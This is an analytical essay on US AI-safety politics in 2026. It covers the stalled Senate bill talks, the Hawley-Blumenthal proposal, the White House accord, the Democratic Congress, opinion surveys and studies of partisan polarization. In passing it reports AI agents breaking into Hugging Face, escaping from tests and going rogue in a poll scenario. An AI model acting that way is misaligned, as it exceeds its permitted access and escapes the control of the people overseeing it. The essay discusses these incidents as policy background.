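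*Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described a dispute over how far the bill should go, one day after Gold had reported its momentum. On 15 September Thune wondered aloud whether the bill would get "any traction", and his deputy, John Barrasso, did not expect a vote. On 29 September Cruz and Klobuchar said there would be no committee action before the election, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Cruz said he was "frustrated" that the two sides had not agreed on a text. The committee could now debate the bill only in the lame duck session, the weeks between the election and the start of the new Congress.

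The main sticking points seem to have been how strict the federal rules would be and whether they would preempt state laws. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, was not taking part in the negotiations in mid-September, but she had given advice on the bill. She opposed a light-touch approach, wanted independent testing, and would not accept preemption if the federal standard was too weak. Cruz had wanted preemption since at least 2025. Stronger federal rules would make it easier for Democrats to give up state laws but harder for Republicans to vote for the bill.

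The prospect of a veto made compromise less attractive to both sides, though none of the negotiators gave this as a reason for waiting. On 14 September Trump suggested that he would not sign new rules for AI. Republicans who voted for the bill would have defied him over a bill that might never become law. Democrats who expected to win seats in November could hope for better terms in January.

Lack of time is a weaker explanation. The House had only four legislative days left before the election, which ruled out a new law by then. But the Senate had about three weeks, and a committee that agreed on a text could have approved it in an afternoon. Kennedy did not think time was the only problem. He told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, that a broader AI bill was impossible before the election and probably in the lame-duck session too.

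### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

Hawley and Blumenthal had a rival proposal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It differed from the plan under negotiation in several ways:

| | Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Thune-Klobuchar plan |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Public | Not public in mid-September |
| Department in charge | Energy | Commerce |
| Developers' main duty | Give the department detailed information about a frontier model before releasing it | Take reasonable precautions against catastrophic risks and prove it on request |
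| Testing | A federal programme to test advanced AI | Government auditors, if the commerce secretary sent them |
| Main dangers discussed | Adverse incidents, including loss of control | Catastrophic risks, such as help with nuclear or biological weapons |
| Power over dangerous models | Disputed | Government could block a release, subject to challenge in court |
| State laws | No override reported | Would block some state laws on catastrophic risk |

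The dispute about powers comes from Reason, whose writers oppose the bill and say it would let the Energy Department nationalize a model if the department thought a disaster was likely enough. Roll Call describes only a programme to test models and evaluate the risk of adverse incidents. Hawley presented his bill as modest, saying the administration was already doing some testing informally and he wanted to "put a little more process around it".

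Unlike the Thune-Klobuchar plan, Hawley's bill explicitly covered loss of control. On X, Cruz described that plan as a response to "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats". Those dangers come from people who misuse AI, like the ones Vance had described in Paris, and national-security hawks find them easier to accept than the idea of a model nobody controls. But Thune was writing the competing plan and decided what the Senate voted on, so Hawley and Blumenthal could only write to the leaders asking for a vote.

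### Agreements outside Congress

On 29 September, the day Everett and Gold reported the stall, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The companies promised to strengthen their internal controls, appoint an outside auditor and make a board committee responsible for the subject, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Johnson had been asking for a White House meeting with the companies since mid-September.

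The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), but courts cannot enforce it. A company that ignores its auditor faces no fine, and the accord does not let the government stop a release. Publicity might still embarrass a company into complying. The administration had already introduced a voluntary security review of advanced models in August, so the accord extended its existing approach.

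The accord does not clearly show what Trump believes about AI risk. Two weeks after calling AI takeover a hoax, he signed an agreement about controlling superintelligence with companies that had warned about it, including one he had blacklisted in February. He did so without admitting the risk. He may have become more worried, but he may also have wanted to show voters that Congress did not need to act.

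Trump had also raised AI with Xi Jinping, China's president. On 25 September the United States announced that the two countries would set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The two governments planned another exchange by November. A warning from one to the other could be very useful if an AI agent attacked a power station and nobody knew who had sent it. But the announcement included no limits on what the two countries' companies could build and no inspections to check them, and a government could hide an incident by not reporting it.

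This dialogue slightly weakens one argument against regulation. Trump and Johnson said America could not slow down because China would not. If that is the obstacle, talks with China are the right place to start, and alignment researchers had been calling for them for years.

### The new Congress

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in January Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats, including allied independents, and at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173. Schumer's spokeswoman promised "comprehensive legislation" on AI's risks to national security, workers and consumers.

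These majorities are large, but not large enough to pass a safety law alone:

| Obstacle | Senate | House |
|---|---|---|
| Passing an ordinary bill | 60 votes to end debate: all Democrats and 4 Republicans | A majority: Democrats alone |
| Overriding a veto, if everyone votes | 67 votes: all Democrats and 11 Republicans | 290 votes: all Democrats and up to 31 Republicans |

On 1 December Senate Democrats re-elected Schumer as their leader by 38 votes to 12. According to *Senate Democrats reelect Schumer as leader, turning back Van Hollen challenge* (Smith and Worcester, 2026), he said afterwards that if Republicans would not cooperate, Democrats would act without them, and he named reconciliation as one way to do it. Republicans used this budget procedure in 2025 for the package that briefly contained the freeze on state AI laws. Democrats could probably use it to fund government testing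 of AI models, but they would struggle to use it to make companies test their own.

Schumer also said his members would discuss whether to change or abolish the 60-vote rule, according to The Korea Times' *Schumer defeats leftist challenge to lead US Senate Democrats* (2026). Even if they abolished it, the president could still veto their bills. WPXI's *The Latest* reports that Trump, speaking about Schumer's victory, said he wanted to make deals with Democrats and mentioned health care, but also reminded reporters that "we have the power of veto".

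Democrats were already arguing about who should write the AI bills. John Hickenlooper asked both candidates for leader to create a select committee on AI. Van Hollen, the losing candidate, wanted a joint House-Senate committee, while Schumer has not said where he stands. Ron Wyden, the incoming Finance Committee chair, told WFTV he would want to see the details. Cruz said taking AI away from his committee and others "makes no sense". In the House, some incoming Democratic chairs were lobbying against a similar panel to protect their own committees' powers.

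Party does not explain this dispute well. Cruz and the Democratic chairs were on the same side because each had a committee to defend. Hickenlooper and Gallego, both Democrats, wanted a new committee, and Paul had proposed a study committee in September. A select committee could help by bringing together the people who understand AI, but it would also annoy the chairs whose support any bill would need.

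Schumer's critics cared more about whether the public could watch than about which committee did the work. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) argues that his nine private forums in 2023 gave technology executives extraordinary access and left the public with little understanding of the bills that followed. Schumer blamed Republicans for abandoning the negotiations. His first request in September 2026 was for another private briefing, though the secrecy was easier to justify this time because the subject was cyberattacks and Chinese access to chips.

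Cruz told WFTV that he hoped the parties would find common ground on catastrophic risk. He had started to talk differently about the risk before the autumn's warnings. In the spring, after Anthropic withheld a powerful model from the public, he said that AI had "very real downside risks", according to Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*. At that point he and Trump still put preemption first. He may be more willing to negotiate over how to address the risk now that he is about to lose his chairmanship. Cantwell, who is likely to replace him, was the Democrat most openly opposed to weak federal rules during the talks.

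Members of both parties are still working together. In November a new House caucus on AI safety attracted more than two dozen members. WFTV describes its founders as three Democrats, but Lau and colleagues name a Republican, Nathaniel Moran of Texas, as one of the three co-chairs. According to Crowell & Moring, Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy have a bill that would let victims of hacking by AI agents sue the companies responsible.

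Other plans could push the parties apart. Lori Trahan may advance her revised FRONTIER Act without Jay Obernolte, its Republican co-author, who has not accepted her changes. Hickenlooper wrote that Democrats had a "two-year audition" before the next presidential election and should deliver AI safety, affordability and accountability. If Democrats campaign on AI safety in 2028, a Republican who helps them pass an AI safety law will also be helping their campaign.

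Preemption remains unsettled too. On 1 December, Doug Fiefia told a panel in Washington that he would bring back his Utah bill (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He thought the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, while states should keep control of matters such as deepfakes and children's safety online. That division could become the basis of a deal, but he still objected to a three-year freeze, which he called "a lifetime in AI".

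### Elections, donors and China

Several of these responses can be explained without assuming that anyone was protecting an identity, most obviously by elections. NBC's exit poll suggests that many voters cared about AI and data centers, so candidates in close races had a reason to sound worried whatever their party, as Rogers did in Michigan and the Democrat Jon Ossoff did in Georgia. This explanation fits Hawley and Kennedy less well, because neither was on the ballot in 2026.

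Donors only partly explain Republican leaders' positions, because there were rich donors on both sides and the leaders still had to choose which to listen to. Johnson repeated Sacks's argument that companies could slow themselves down, which suited the investors who opposed regulation. But Musk, who spent far more on the election than either AI network, had just endorsed Amodei's call. Two days later, Trump said the danger was a hoax.

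Trump and Johnson said China was their reason. That fits Johnson fairly well, since in November he and Jeffries both supported adding limits on chip exports to the annual defence bill. It fits Trump badly, because in December 2025 his administration agreed to let Nvidia sell advanced H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026 officials had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for buyers in China, though none had shipped yet. A president whose main fear was that China would win the AI race would be unlikely to allow such sales. Thune also wanted to stay ahead of China, but he thought Congress could regulate the gravest risks without causing the United States to fall behind.

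Identity explains Trump's choice of words better than it explains the failed talks. The negotiators were willing to be seen together and agreed that the risk deserved a law, but they disagreed over its terms, and the president was unlikely to sign it. Congress also fails to pass many bills that have nothing to do with AI. A bipartisan bill to protect children on the internet has stalled repeatedly, even though no senator would be embarrassed to be seen with its supporters. Senator Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, asked AP why anyone expected action on AI from a Congress that could not pass a budget. A crisis can sometimes overcome this gridlock, as Congress passed major bipartisan laws on infrastructure, semiconductors and guns after the pandemic and the attack on the Capitol.

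## Surveys of officials and voters: beliefs divide less than policies

Anonymous surveys are a better guide to what politicians privately think about AI than senators' statements in September 2026, which were meant for an audience. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports an anonymous survey conducted about six months before ChatGPT's release and again about six months after. Democratic and Republican officials expected much the same effects from AI but wanted different policies.

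### Local officials in 2022 and 2023

CivicPulse, a nonprofit that surveys elected officials, drew random samples of officials from counties, municipalities and townships with more than 1,000 residents. The survey had 524 respondents in 2022 and another 504 in 2023. Across both years, 57% were Republicans and 36% were Democrats. They rated on a five-point scale how far they agreed that "AI should be regulated by the government".

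| Agreed or strongly agreed | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| Republicans | 43% | 68% |
| All officials | 56% | 74% |
| Party gap | 32 points | 16 points |

Support for regulation rose in both parties, and the gap between them halved. The overall rise was statistically significant, but the difference between the parties' rises was not, so the narrowing may be partly due to chance. Each year's sample was drawn separately, so we can't tell whether any particular official changed their mind.

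The survey also asked about 17 possible effects of AI between 2025 and 2050, including effects on jobs, surveillance and the chance of a war between great powers. After adjusting for age, education and other characteristics, Hatz and colleagues found a significant party difference on only two of them: Republicans expected worse effects on physical health and quality of life. But the parties differed significantly on 13 of the 15 specific policies, and Democrats were more in favor of all 13. Each official was asked about at least half of the effects but only a third of the policies, so a shortage of answers about the effects can't explain why the parties differed on so few of them.

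Some of the policies would have divided the parties even without AI, because they raise older disagreements about taxes and welfare. On the five-point scale, Democrats and Republicans in 2022 were about 1.7 points apart on a universal basic income, but only about 0.6 points apart on rules to make AI systems safe, robust and fair. Republicans who reject a basic income as a response to AI would presumably reject it for other purposes too.

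This survey did not measure beliefs about catastrophe either. Its list of 17 effects did not include loss of control over AI. The closest was great power war, which 56% of officials thought AI would make more likely, with no significant difference between the parties. On a separate question about AI's overall effect on the country up to 2100, the share expecting a negative effect rose from 35% to 55% in a year. But an official could expect a negative effect because of harm to privacy and mental health, and still dismiss the idea of rogue AI.

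The Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker run by effective altruists, paid for the survey, so critics of effective altruism might distrust it. However, the researchers filed their analysis plan before looking at the results and published their departures from it.

The second survey finished in June 2023, before Politico reported on the Horizon fellows, before Biden's executive order, and well before the fight over SB 1047 or Vance's speech in Paris, so it is best read as a baseline from before most of the sorting described so far. Its respondents were also local officials rather than members of Congress. More than half thought they were unlikely to make decisions about AI in the next few years, and more than half felt too poorly informed to do so. A super PAC is also unlikely to spend $8 million to defeat a township official over an AI bill. If Fiorina is right that sorting is strongest among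 national politicians and activists, Congress was probably more divided than these officials, even in 2023.

### What voters worry about and whom they trust

Evidence about the public is more recent. Since 2021 the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organization, has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) compares the parties on this question and on trust in regulators, counting independents who lean towards a party as members of it.

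| Pew's question | Date | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI | 2023 | 46% | 59% | Republicans 13 points higher |
| More concerned than excited about AI | June 2025 | 51% | 50% | Democrats 1 point higher |
| Trust the United States to regulate AI effectively | March 2025 | 36% | 54% | Republicans 18 points higher |
| Trust the European Union to regulate AI effectively | March 2025 | 54% | About 33% | Democrats about 21 points higher |

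Republicans used to be more worried than Democrats, but their concern fell after 2023, while Democrats' concern, which was 31% in 2021, kept rising. The near-tie in Pew's 2025 survey is therefore weaker evidence of agreement than it looks, because the survey took place as the two trends crossed. If both trends continued, Democrats would have been clearly more worried by 2026.

The gaps in trust are much wider, and they seem to depend on who is in power. In *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP*, a chart from the same survey, shows that Democrats now had less confidence than Republicans, a reversal from 2024. Trump had succeeded Biden between the two surveys. The simplest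 explanation is that people trust regulators appointed by their own side.

Americans disagree much less about whether to regulate AI more. In a 2026 University of Pennsylvania survey, nearly two-thirds, including majorities of both parties, said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI (Weingarten 2026, *Most Americans say government regulates AI 'too little,' survey shows*). Tech Brew (2025) lists three other polls that found similar bipartisan agreement on AI. One came from the AI Policy Institute, which favors regulation and also polled Californians on SB 1047, but the other two were for universities.

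ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse*, which puts the Pennsylvania sample at 1,330 adult citizens, claims that the party gap almost disappears on AI regulation but is between 65 and 76 points on almost every other issue. This seems to confuse the question of whether the government had done too little with the question of whether Kamala Harris would have done a better job than Trump. On the second question, which appears to come from the same survey, the parties were still far apart on AI regulation, though less so than on immigration, inflation or the economy, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI*. In each party, 22% thought Harris would have done about as well as Trump on AI regulation, compared with 6% or 7% on immigration.

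A Democrat and a Republican can both want more regulation but disagree about who should write it. The FRONTIER Act raises the same problem because it gives so much power to Trump's commerce secretary. Support for "more" regulation is also weak evidence of which kind voters want. Some of them may have been thinking of deepfakes or lost jobs, which a bill on frontier models would do little about.

### Left, right and fear of losing control

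*Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analyzes a German survey that came closer to the subject of catastrophe. A polling company interviewed 1,506 people by telephone for the federal government in June 2023, and about 70% agreed at least somewhat that they feared AI would become uncontrollable.

The researchers built a statistical model of which answers help to predict which others. How people intended to vote (left, right or other) explained about 13% of the variation in whether they wanted legal requirements for AI, but almost none of the variation in fear of uncontrollable AI. This is the most direct support for the idea that beliefs about the danger divide people less than policies do, though it comes from another country and from before most of the events in Washington. The policy gap was also small, as the model's estimates of support for legal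 requirements were 94% among left-wing voters and 88% among right-wing ones.

Even among Germans who saw AI at least partly as a risk, voting intention helped to predict support for legal requirements. The model showed no direct link between the two for those who saw AI at least partly as an opportunity.

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, tested the role of ideology in December 2025 with a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between pairs of imaginary proposals whose features vary at random. Researchers can then work out how much each feature affects the choice.

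Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Their proposals varied in three ways:

- whether the main aim was safety or innovation;
- whether governments or technology companies would be in charge;
- whether the rules would be national or international.

In a survey of 2,012 Americans, people chose a proposal aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than one aimed at innovation, about four times the effect of either of the other two features. They also preferred government to company control, but had no clear preference between national and international rules. Left-right ideology did not predict which proposals people preferred, or whether they thought AI needed regulating at all. Perceived risk did, since people who thought AI was risky or unpredictable cared more about safety.

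There are several reasons to doubt that ideology would matter as little when American politicians vote on an AI bill. The result on ideology pools seven countries, and "left" and "right" do not mean the same thing in China as in the United States, so averaging could hide an American divide. Ideology is also not the same as party. A conservative who distrusts Trump and one who supports him might put themselves at the same point on the scale. The proposals named no party or politician, whereas a real bill has sponsors, and the president may have called the subject a hoax.

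Members of Congress may also care less about safety than their voters do. Lundgren and Tallberg found that respondents with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs favored safety over innovation less strongly than everyone else, and most legislators fit that description. The experiment covered AI in workplaces, policing and war, and respondents might have answered differently about a system escaping its developer's control.

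### What the exit polls measured

In the exit polls of November 2026, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. The gap between Democrats and Republicans was 26 points in NBC's poll, compared with the one-point gap in concern that Pew found in 2025. This difference alone does not show that fear of AI had become a Democratic cause within 18 months.

The exit poll can't support that conclusion, because its question combined AI with data centers. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) read the result as being about data centers. The question also measured importance rather than support or opposition, so a voter who wanted many more data centers could have called them a crucial factor.

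Voters' views of data centers were less partisan than the 26-point gap suggests. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported that large majorities, nationally and in every Senate battleground, opposed having a data center in their community. Most Republicans were opposed too, but they still mostly voted for Republican candidates. Democrats gained from the issue because most opponents of data centers voted for them.

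A Hart Research poll found that Democrats had a 21-point advantage on AI data centers among battleground voters, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). Climate Power, the group that publicized the poll, wants politicians to treat data centers as an energy issue, so it had a reason to highlight this result. The result shows which party voters preferred on data centers, but not whether they expected a disaster.

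### Signs of a wider gap in 2026

In Pew's most recent survey on concern, from June 2026, 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, almost the same as in each of the previous three years. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) breaks this figure down by age but not by party, so it doesn't show whether the parties moved in opposite directions, as they did between 2023 and 2025. Over that period, overall concern fell by only two points, while Republican concern fell by nine and Democratic concern rose by five.

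Opinions of AI companies have clearly diverged. Democrats and Republicans viewed them about equally favorably in 2024, according to an Axios Harris poll reported by The Washington Times (2026). By May 2026 Democrats had almost no favorable view of them, and Republicans' views had become more positive. These opinions probably affect how dangerous voters think AI models are, because most voters can't judge the danger for themselves, though people can dislike a company without fearing its product.

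The evidence supports the claim that beliefs divide the parties less than policies well for local officials in 2023, but less well for voters in 2026. Voters in the two parties differed little in their general worry about AI in 2025 or their desire for more regulation in 2026. They differed much more on whether to trust the government and the companies. None of these American party gaps concerns the chance of a catastrophe, so belief in that risk could be more or less partisan than general worry.

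If Democrats have become the more worried party since 2025, they didn't necessarily get that worry from their leaders. The share of adults under 30 who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 39% in 2024 to 55% in 2026. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), a survey of about 80,000 voters, suggests that young voters were less likely to back House Republicans in 2026 than to support Trump in 2024. If worried young people left the Republicans over the cost of living, the party gap on AI would grow without anyone changing their mind about AI. Pew could check this because its respondents belong to a panel it surveys regularly.

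## Does sorting make later agreement harder?

The parties disagree over whom to trust, and this strongly affects how they respond to new warnings about AI. Two officials who start with the same opinion can draw different conclusions from the same report if one of them distrusts the people who wrote it.

### How distrust weakens a warning

Suppose an official thinks a danger has a 10% chance of being real, and a research group then reports that it is real. Honest researchers make mistakes, so an honest group would report the danger with probability 0.9 if it were real and 0.1 if it were not. A partisan group would report it whether or not it was real. The official can't tell which kind of group this is, so she gives a probability *t* that it is honest.

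Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives her new estimate:

new estimate = 0.1 × (1 − 0.1*t*) ÷ [0.1 × (1 − 0.1*t*) + 0.9 × (1 − 0.9*t*)]

If the danger is real, her chance of hearing the report is 1 − 0.1*t*, the sum of 0.9*t* for an honest group and 1 − *t* for a partisan one. Similarly, if the danger is not real, her chance is 1 − 0.9*t*.

| Chance that the group is honest | Estimate after one report | Estimate after a second report from the same group |
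|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 90% |
| 90% | 35% | 46% |
| 50% | 16% | 17% |
| 20% | 12% | 12% |

Even a little suspicion lowers the official's estimate a lot. After one report, her estimate is 15 percentage points lower if she trusts the group 90% than if she trusts it completely. A second report from the same group raises it only a little, because a partisan group would have sent that report too. If a separate group that she also half trusts confirms the danger instead, her estimate rises to 25%.

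This official is reasoning correctly from what she believes about the source, not protecting an identity or misreading anything. Accusing her of bias would therefore be unfair and probably wouldn't change her mind. The harm from sorting comes earlier, when it gives her a reason to think the group speaks for the other side.

The result changes if the group is biased toward denying the danger. Suppose a partisan group would never admit the danger. If the group does admit it, the official can infer that it is honest, and her estimate rises to 50% however little she trusted it before. OpenAI's admission that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face should therefore have carried more weight than the same claim from an effective altruist. But David Sacks and his allies thought that AI companies profit from alarm, and anyone who agrees with them would expect a partisan OpenAI to make frightening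 disclosures anyway. Democrats now think much worse of AI companies than Republicans do, according to The Washington Times, so they may instead discount a company's assurance that its model is safe.

The example applies only when an official has to rely on someone else's claim. Hugging Face could confirm that it had been attacked, so nobody needed to trust OpenAI on that point. The chance that a future model will escape permanently is much harder to check.

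### How parties end up on a side

Republicans were the more worried party in 2023, so it was not obvious that Democrats would become the party of AI safety. *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization* (Macy, Deri and colleagues, 2019) suggests that which party takes which side can depend heavily on who speaks first.

They recruited 4,581 Americans online, half of them Democrats and half Republicans, for two experiments. In each, they randomly divided participants into ten separate "worlds" and asked them to agree or disagree with up to 20 statements on unfamiliar subjects, such as robot lawyers and a ban on cryptocurrencies. Participants in eight of the worlds could see which party had been more likely to agree so far, while those in the other two could not.

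In the first experiment, the parties did not differ significantly on any statement in the two worlds without this information. In the other eight worlds, the average gap between the parties was 29 percentage points among people who identified strongly with their party and 21 points among everyone else, more than double the gaps in the first two. But on 13 of the 20 statements, Democrats were the more favourable party in some of these eight worlds and Republicans in others. Between any two of the eight, there was about an even chance (49%) that the parties had swapped sides on a statement.

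The first ten people to answer had a large influence. Their party split on a statement had a correlation of 0.67 with the split among everyone who answered later (1 would be a perfect match). The opinions people gave without seeing any party information predicted that later split less well, although the paper gives two different figures for the correlation, 0.18 and 0.43.

The second experiment offered $100 for correctly predicting which party would agree with each statement. Before giving their own opinions, participants also had to choose an explanation for their party's position. People copied their party less, and the first ten answers became worse predictors of the rest (0.42) than the answers people gave without party information (0.69). Thinking about the subject seems to have reduced the party label's influence.

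The parties' views on AI resemble their views on these statements a little. Between 2024 and 2026, the parties swapped places on whether they trusted the government to regulate AI, according to the Pew Research Center. But they had a reason to differ on AI regulation from the start, because Democrats tend to favour regulating companies in general. In 2022, the local officials surveyed by Hatz and colleagues already differed by party on whether the government should regulate AI.

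The experiments are much weaker evidence that a side is permanent once taken. Macy and colleagues showed participants which party was ahead but not by how much, partly because this makes an early lead hard to reverse. The experiments also didn't test what happens if a party leader changes position or an alarming report comes out partway through.

### A shared threat in a divided legislature

*Polarization and tipping points* (Macy, Ma and colleagues, 2021) uses a computer model to study what happens when a common threat hits a legislature that is already divided. The model has 100 legislators, 50 in each party. Each holds a position on ten issues, from −1 (complete opposition) to +1 (complete support), and these positions start out random and unrelated to party. At each step, one legislator meets another and moves towards or away from that person's positions, depending on how different the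 two are.

The researchers varied four things:

- **α** is intolerance, or how little disagreement a legislator will put up with.
- **β** is the weight legislators give to party, as opposed to issues, when judging how different someone is.
- **γ** is the importance of the shared threat compared with everything else.
- **σ** is how extreme positions have become when the threat arrives.

Before the threat arrives, the distance between two legislators is

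*D* = β × (party distance) + (1 − β) × (issue distance)

where party distance is 0 for members of the same party and 1 for opponents. The chance that one legislator moves towards the other is

*P* = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(10 × (*D* − (1 − α))))

Suppose two legislators have a small issue distance of 0.2, and α and β are both 0.5. If they belong to the same party, *D* is 0.1 and they have about a 98% chance of moving closer. If they belong to different parties, *D* is 0.6 and the chance falls to about 27%, so they usually move further apart.

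In their model of a legislature, Macy and colleagues found that this kind of division is easier to create than to undo. With intolerance set low, at 0.1, the parties came back together only after party identity fell far below the level that had first split them. At 0.3, the parties stayed apart even when party identity fell to zero, because by then they disagreed about nearly everything.

The researchers then added the threat as an eleventh issue on which every legislator began in complete agreement. The threat nearly always reunited the parties if it was important enough, and almost never did if it was unimportant. For threats of intermediate importance, the outcome depended on how divided the parties already were. With γ at 0.45 and σ at 0.65, the legislature recovered in about half of the runs. In the rest, the old divisions spread to the threat, and legislators split over it too.

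In this model, the parties can fail to unite against a threat even though they have not sorted on it when it arrives. If Congress works at all like this, keeping AI out of party politics would not be enough to secure later agreement, because members already disagree about so much else. Macy and colleagues point to the pandemic, when wearing a mask became a sign of party loyalty.

They also make "no claims about the model's predictive accuracy", and there are good reasons for that caution. The legislators in their model have no leaders, donors, voters or elections, so they can't lose a seat or trade a vote on AI for a vote on farm subsidies. The results also depend heavily on the assumption that people move away from those they dislike. *Modeling the emergence of affective polarization in the social media society* (Törnberg, Andersson and colleagues, 2021) found in a separate model that division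 was hard to reverse past a tipping point, but two models can agree without either resembling Congress. After the laboratory incidents of 2026, Congress did neither of the things the first model predicts. Senators from both parties negotiated but failed to finish a bill.

### Politicians and unwelcome numbers

Advocates may hope that more evidence will persuade officials who distrust a warning. In November 2014, researchers tested a similar idea by writing to all 2,445 members of Denmark's city councils, 954 of whom took part.

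Researchers gave some councillors invented figures on how many parents were satisfied with two schools and asked which school did better. The satisfaction rates were 84% and 75%, but the councillors saw only the numbers of parents and had to calculate the rates. Others did the same exercise with road maintenance. When the researchers called the two suppliers A and B, about three-quarters of the councillors answered correctly, whatever they thought of privatization.

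The researchers told other councillors that one supplier was public and the other private. Between 84% and 98% of those whose opinions the figures most strongly supported then answered correctly, compared with 38% to 61% of those whose opinions the figures most strongly contradicted.

All the councillors then compared public and private rehabilitation centres using one, three or five sets of figures, all favouring the same centre. When the private centre did better, the gap in correct answers between the strongest supporters and opponents of private provision grew from 28 points with one set to 50 points with five. Most of the increase came from councillors whose views matched the figures, who read them more accurately when given more sets. Accuracy hardly changed among those whose views conflicted with the figures. The gap also grew when the public centre did better, but that increase could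 have been due to chance.

The councillors had nothing at stake in these exercises and knew the figures were invented. Some may have relied on what they already knew about public services, despite instructions not to. The experiments also measured ideology, not party loyalty. Still, they involved real politicians, whose opinions affected their answers about as much as ordinary Danes' opinions did. *Motivated reasoning and policy information*, a follow-up, found politicians more resistant than the public to attempts to reduce this kind of bias.

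This is discouraging for laws like SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which rely heavily on making developers publish information. Safety plans and incident reports may help officials who are already concerned about AI risk write better rules. The Danish results suggest that these documents will do less to persuade other officials. That fits what happened in September 2026, when most politicians argued more urgently for what they already wanted.

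### Party labels on AI proposals

Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, tested party labels on AI policy directly by surveying almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, which opposes preemption. They told each person that a candidate in the local congressional race was a Democrat or a Republican and held one of three positions, both chosen at random. They then asked whether this made the person more or less likely to vote for the candidate.

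Trump voters and Harris voters both preferred candidates who would make AI companies liable for harm to children. Republican candidates who supported preemption lost support in the 17 states where Trump had done best in 2024, even among voters on their own side, but not elsewhere. A Republican in a safe seat may therefore risk more by following the president on preemption than by defying him. Doug Fiefia's easy primary win in Utah is consistent with this.

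People are bad at predicting how they will vote, and none of the three positions was about catastrophe. But in a separate question, 69% of voters wanted major fines for a company whose AI system went rogue and shut down a power plant. Support was generally higher in the five Republican-leaning states that Toscano and Stone studied closely.

The experiment varied the candidate's party but not the community behind the proposal. A researcher could test whether the "doomer" label matters by showing legislators the same bill and telling a random half that effective altruists had drafted it.

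Colorado offers some evidence that a partisan fight over one AI bill need not prevent cross-party support for a later one. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) describes how the state passed a law in 2021 on discrimination by insurers' algorithms. Insurance associations and chambers of commerce testified against the bill or asked for radical changes, civil rights and consumer groups supported it, and the vote followed party lines. A year later, the legislature restricted police and school use of facial recognition. This bill was stricter in some ways, yet it won more Republican votes, including those of some vocal opponents of the insurance bill.

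Jacobson and colleagues suggest that academic witnesses may have helped, since six supported the facial recognition bill and none had testified on insurance. Racial discrimination had also dominated the insurance debate, but it was only one of several concerns about facial recognition. We can't separate these explanations, but legislators who had split along party lines on AI one year evidently did not feel bound to do so the next.

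A bill's content affected its support in other states too. An Idaho bill on software that helps judges decide whom to release before trial originally required proof that the software was free of bias. The legislature passed the bill unanimously after its Republican sponsor dropped that requirement and kept the one for transparency. In Illinois, Republicans had supported a rule that employers must tell applicants when AI assesses their video interviews, but two years later some voted against a Democratic proposal to have employers report applicants' race.

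Jacobson and colleagues conclude that parties cooperate more easily when a technology seems to create a new problem than when it worsens one they already fight about. AI agents escaping from a test are a new problem. But agreement on weak rules may not last once somebody proposes strong ones. In a survey of state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022, 67% of Democrats but only 38% of Republicans preferred formal regulation to softer oversight, though only 129 legislators, about 2% of those invited, took part.

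### Climate, ozone and prisons

Three older issues show more of what happens over decades.

| | US climate policy | Montreal Protocol | Prison reform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who paid | Energy companies and nearly everyone who used fuel | A few chemical companies and their customers | Few people; states expected to save money |
| Messengers whom Republicans trusted | Some at first, but fewer over time | Members of Reagan's own government | Prominent conservatives |
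| Remedy | Changing most of the energy system | Replacing one family of chemicals | Shorter sentences and more treatment for some offenders |
| Result | A wide party gap and laws that the other party repealed in part | A unanimous Senate vote | State laws and a bipartisan federal law |

In 1988 George H. W. Bush campaigned on fighting the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect", and as president he signed the United Nations climate convention. In the late 1990s Gallup found Republicans and Democrats about equally likely to say that global warming had begun. By 2008 the gap between them was more than 30 points. Macy and colleagues use global warming as their example of people moving away from the views of a group they dislike, though fossil fuel companies also spent heavily to persuade Republicans to oppose emissions limits.

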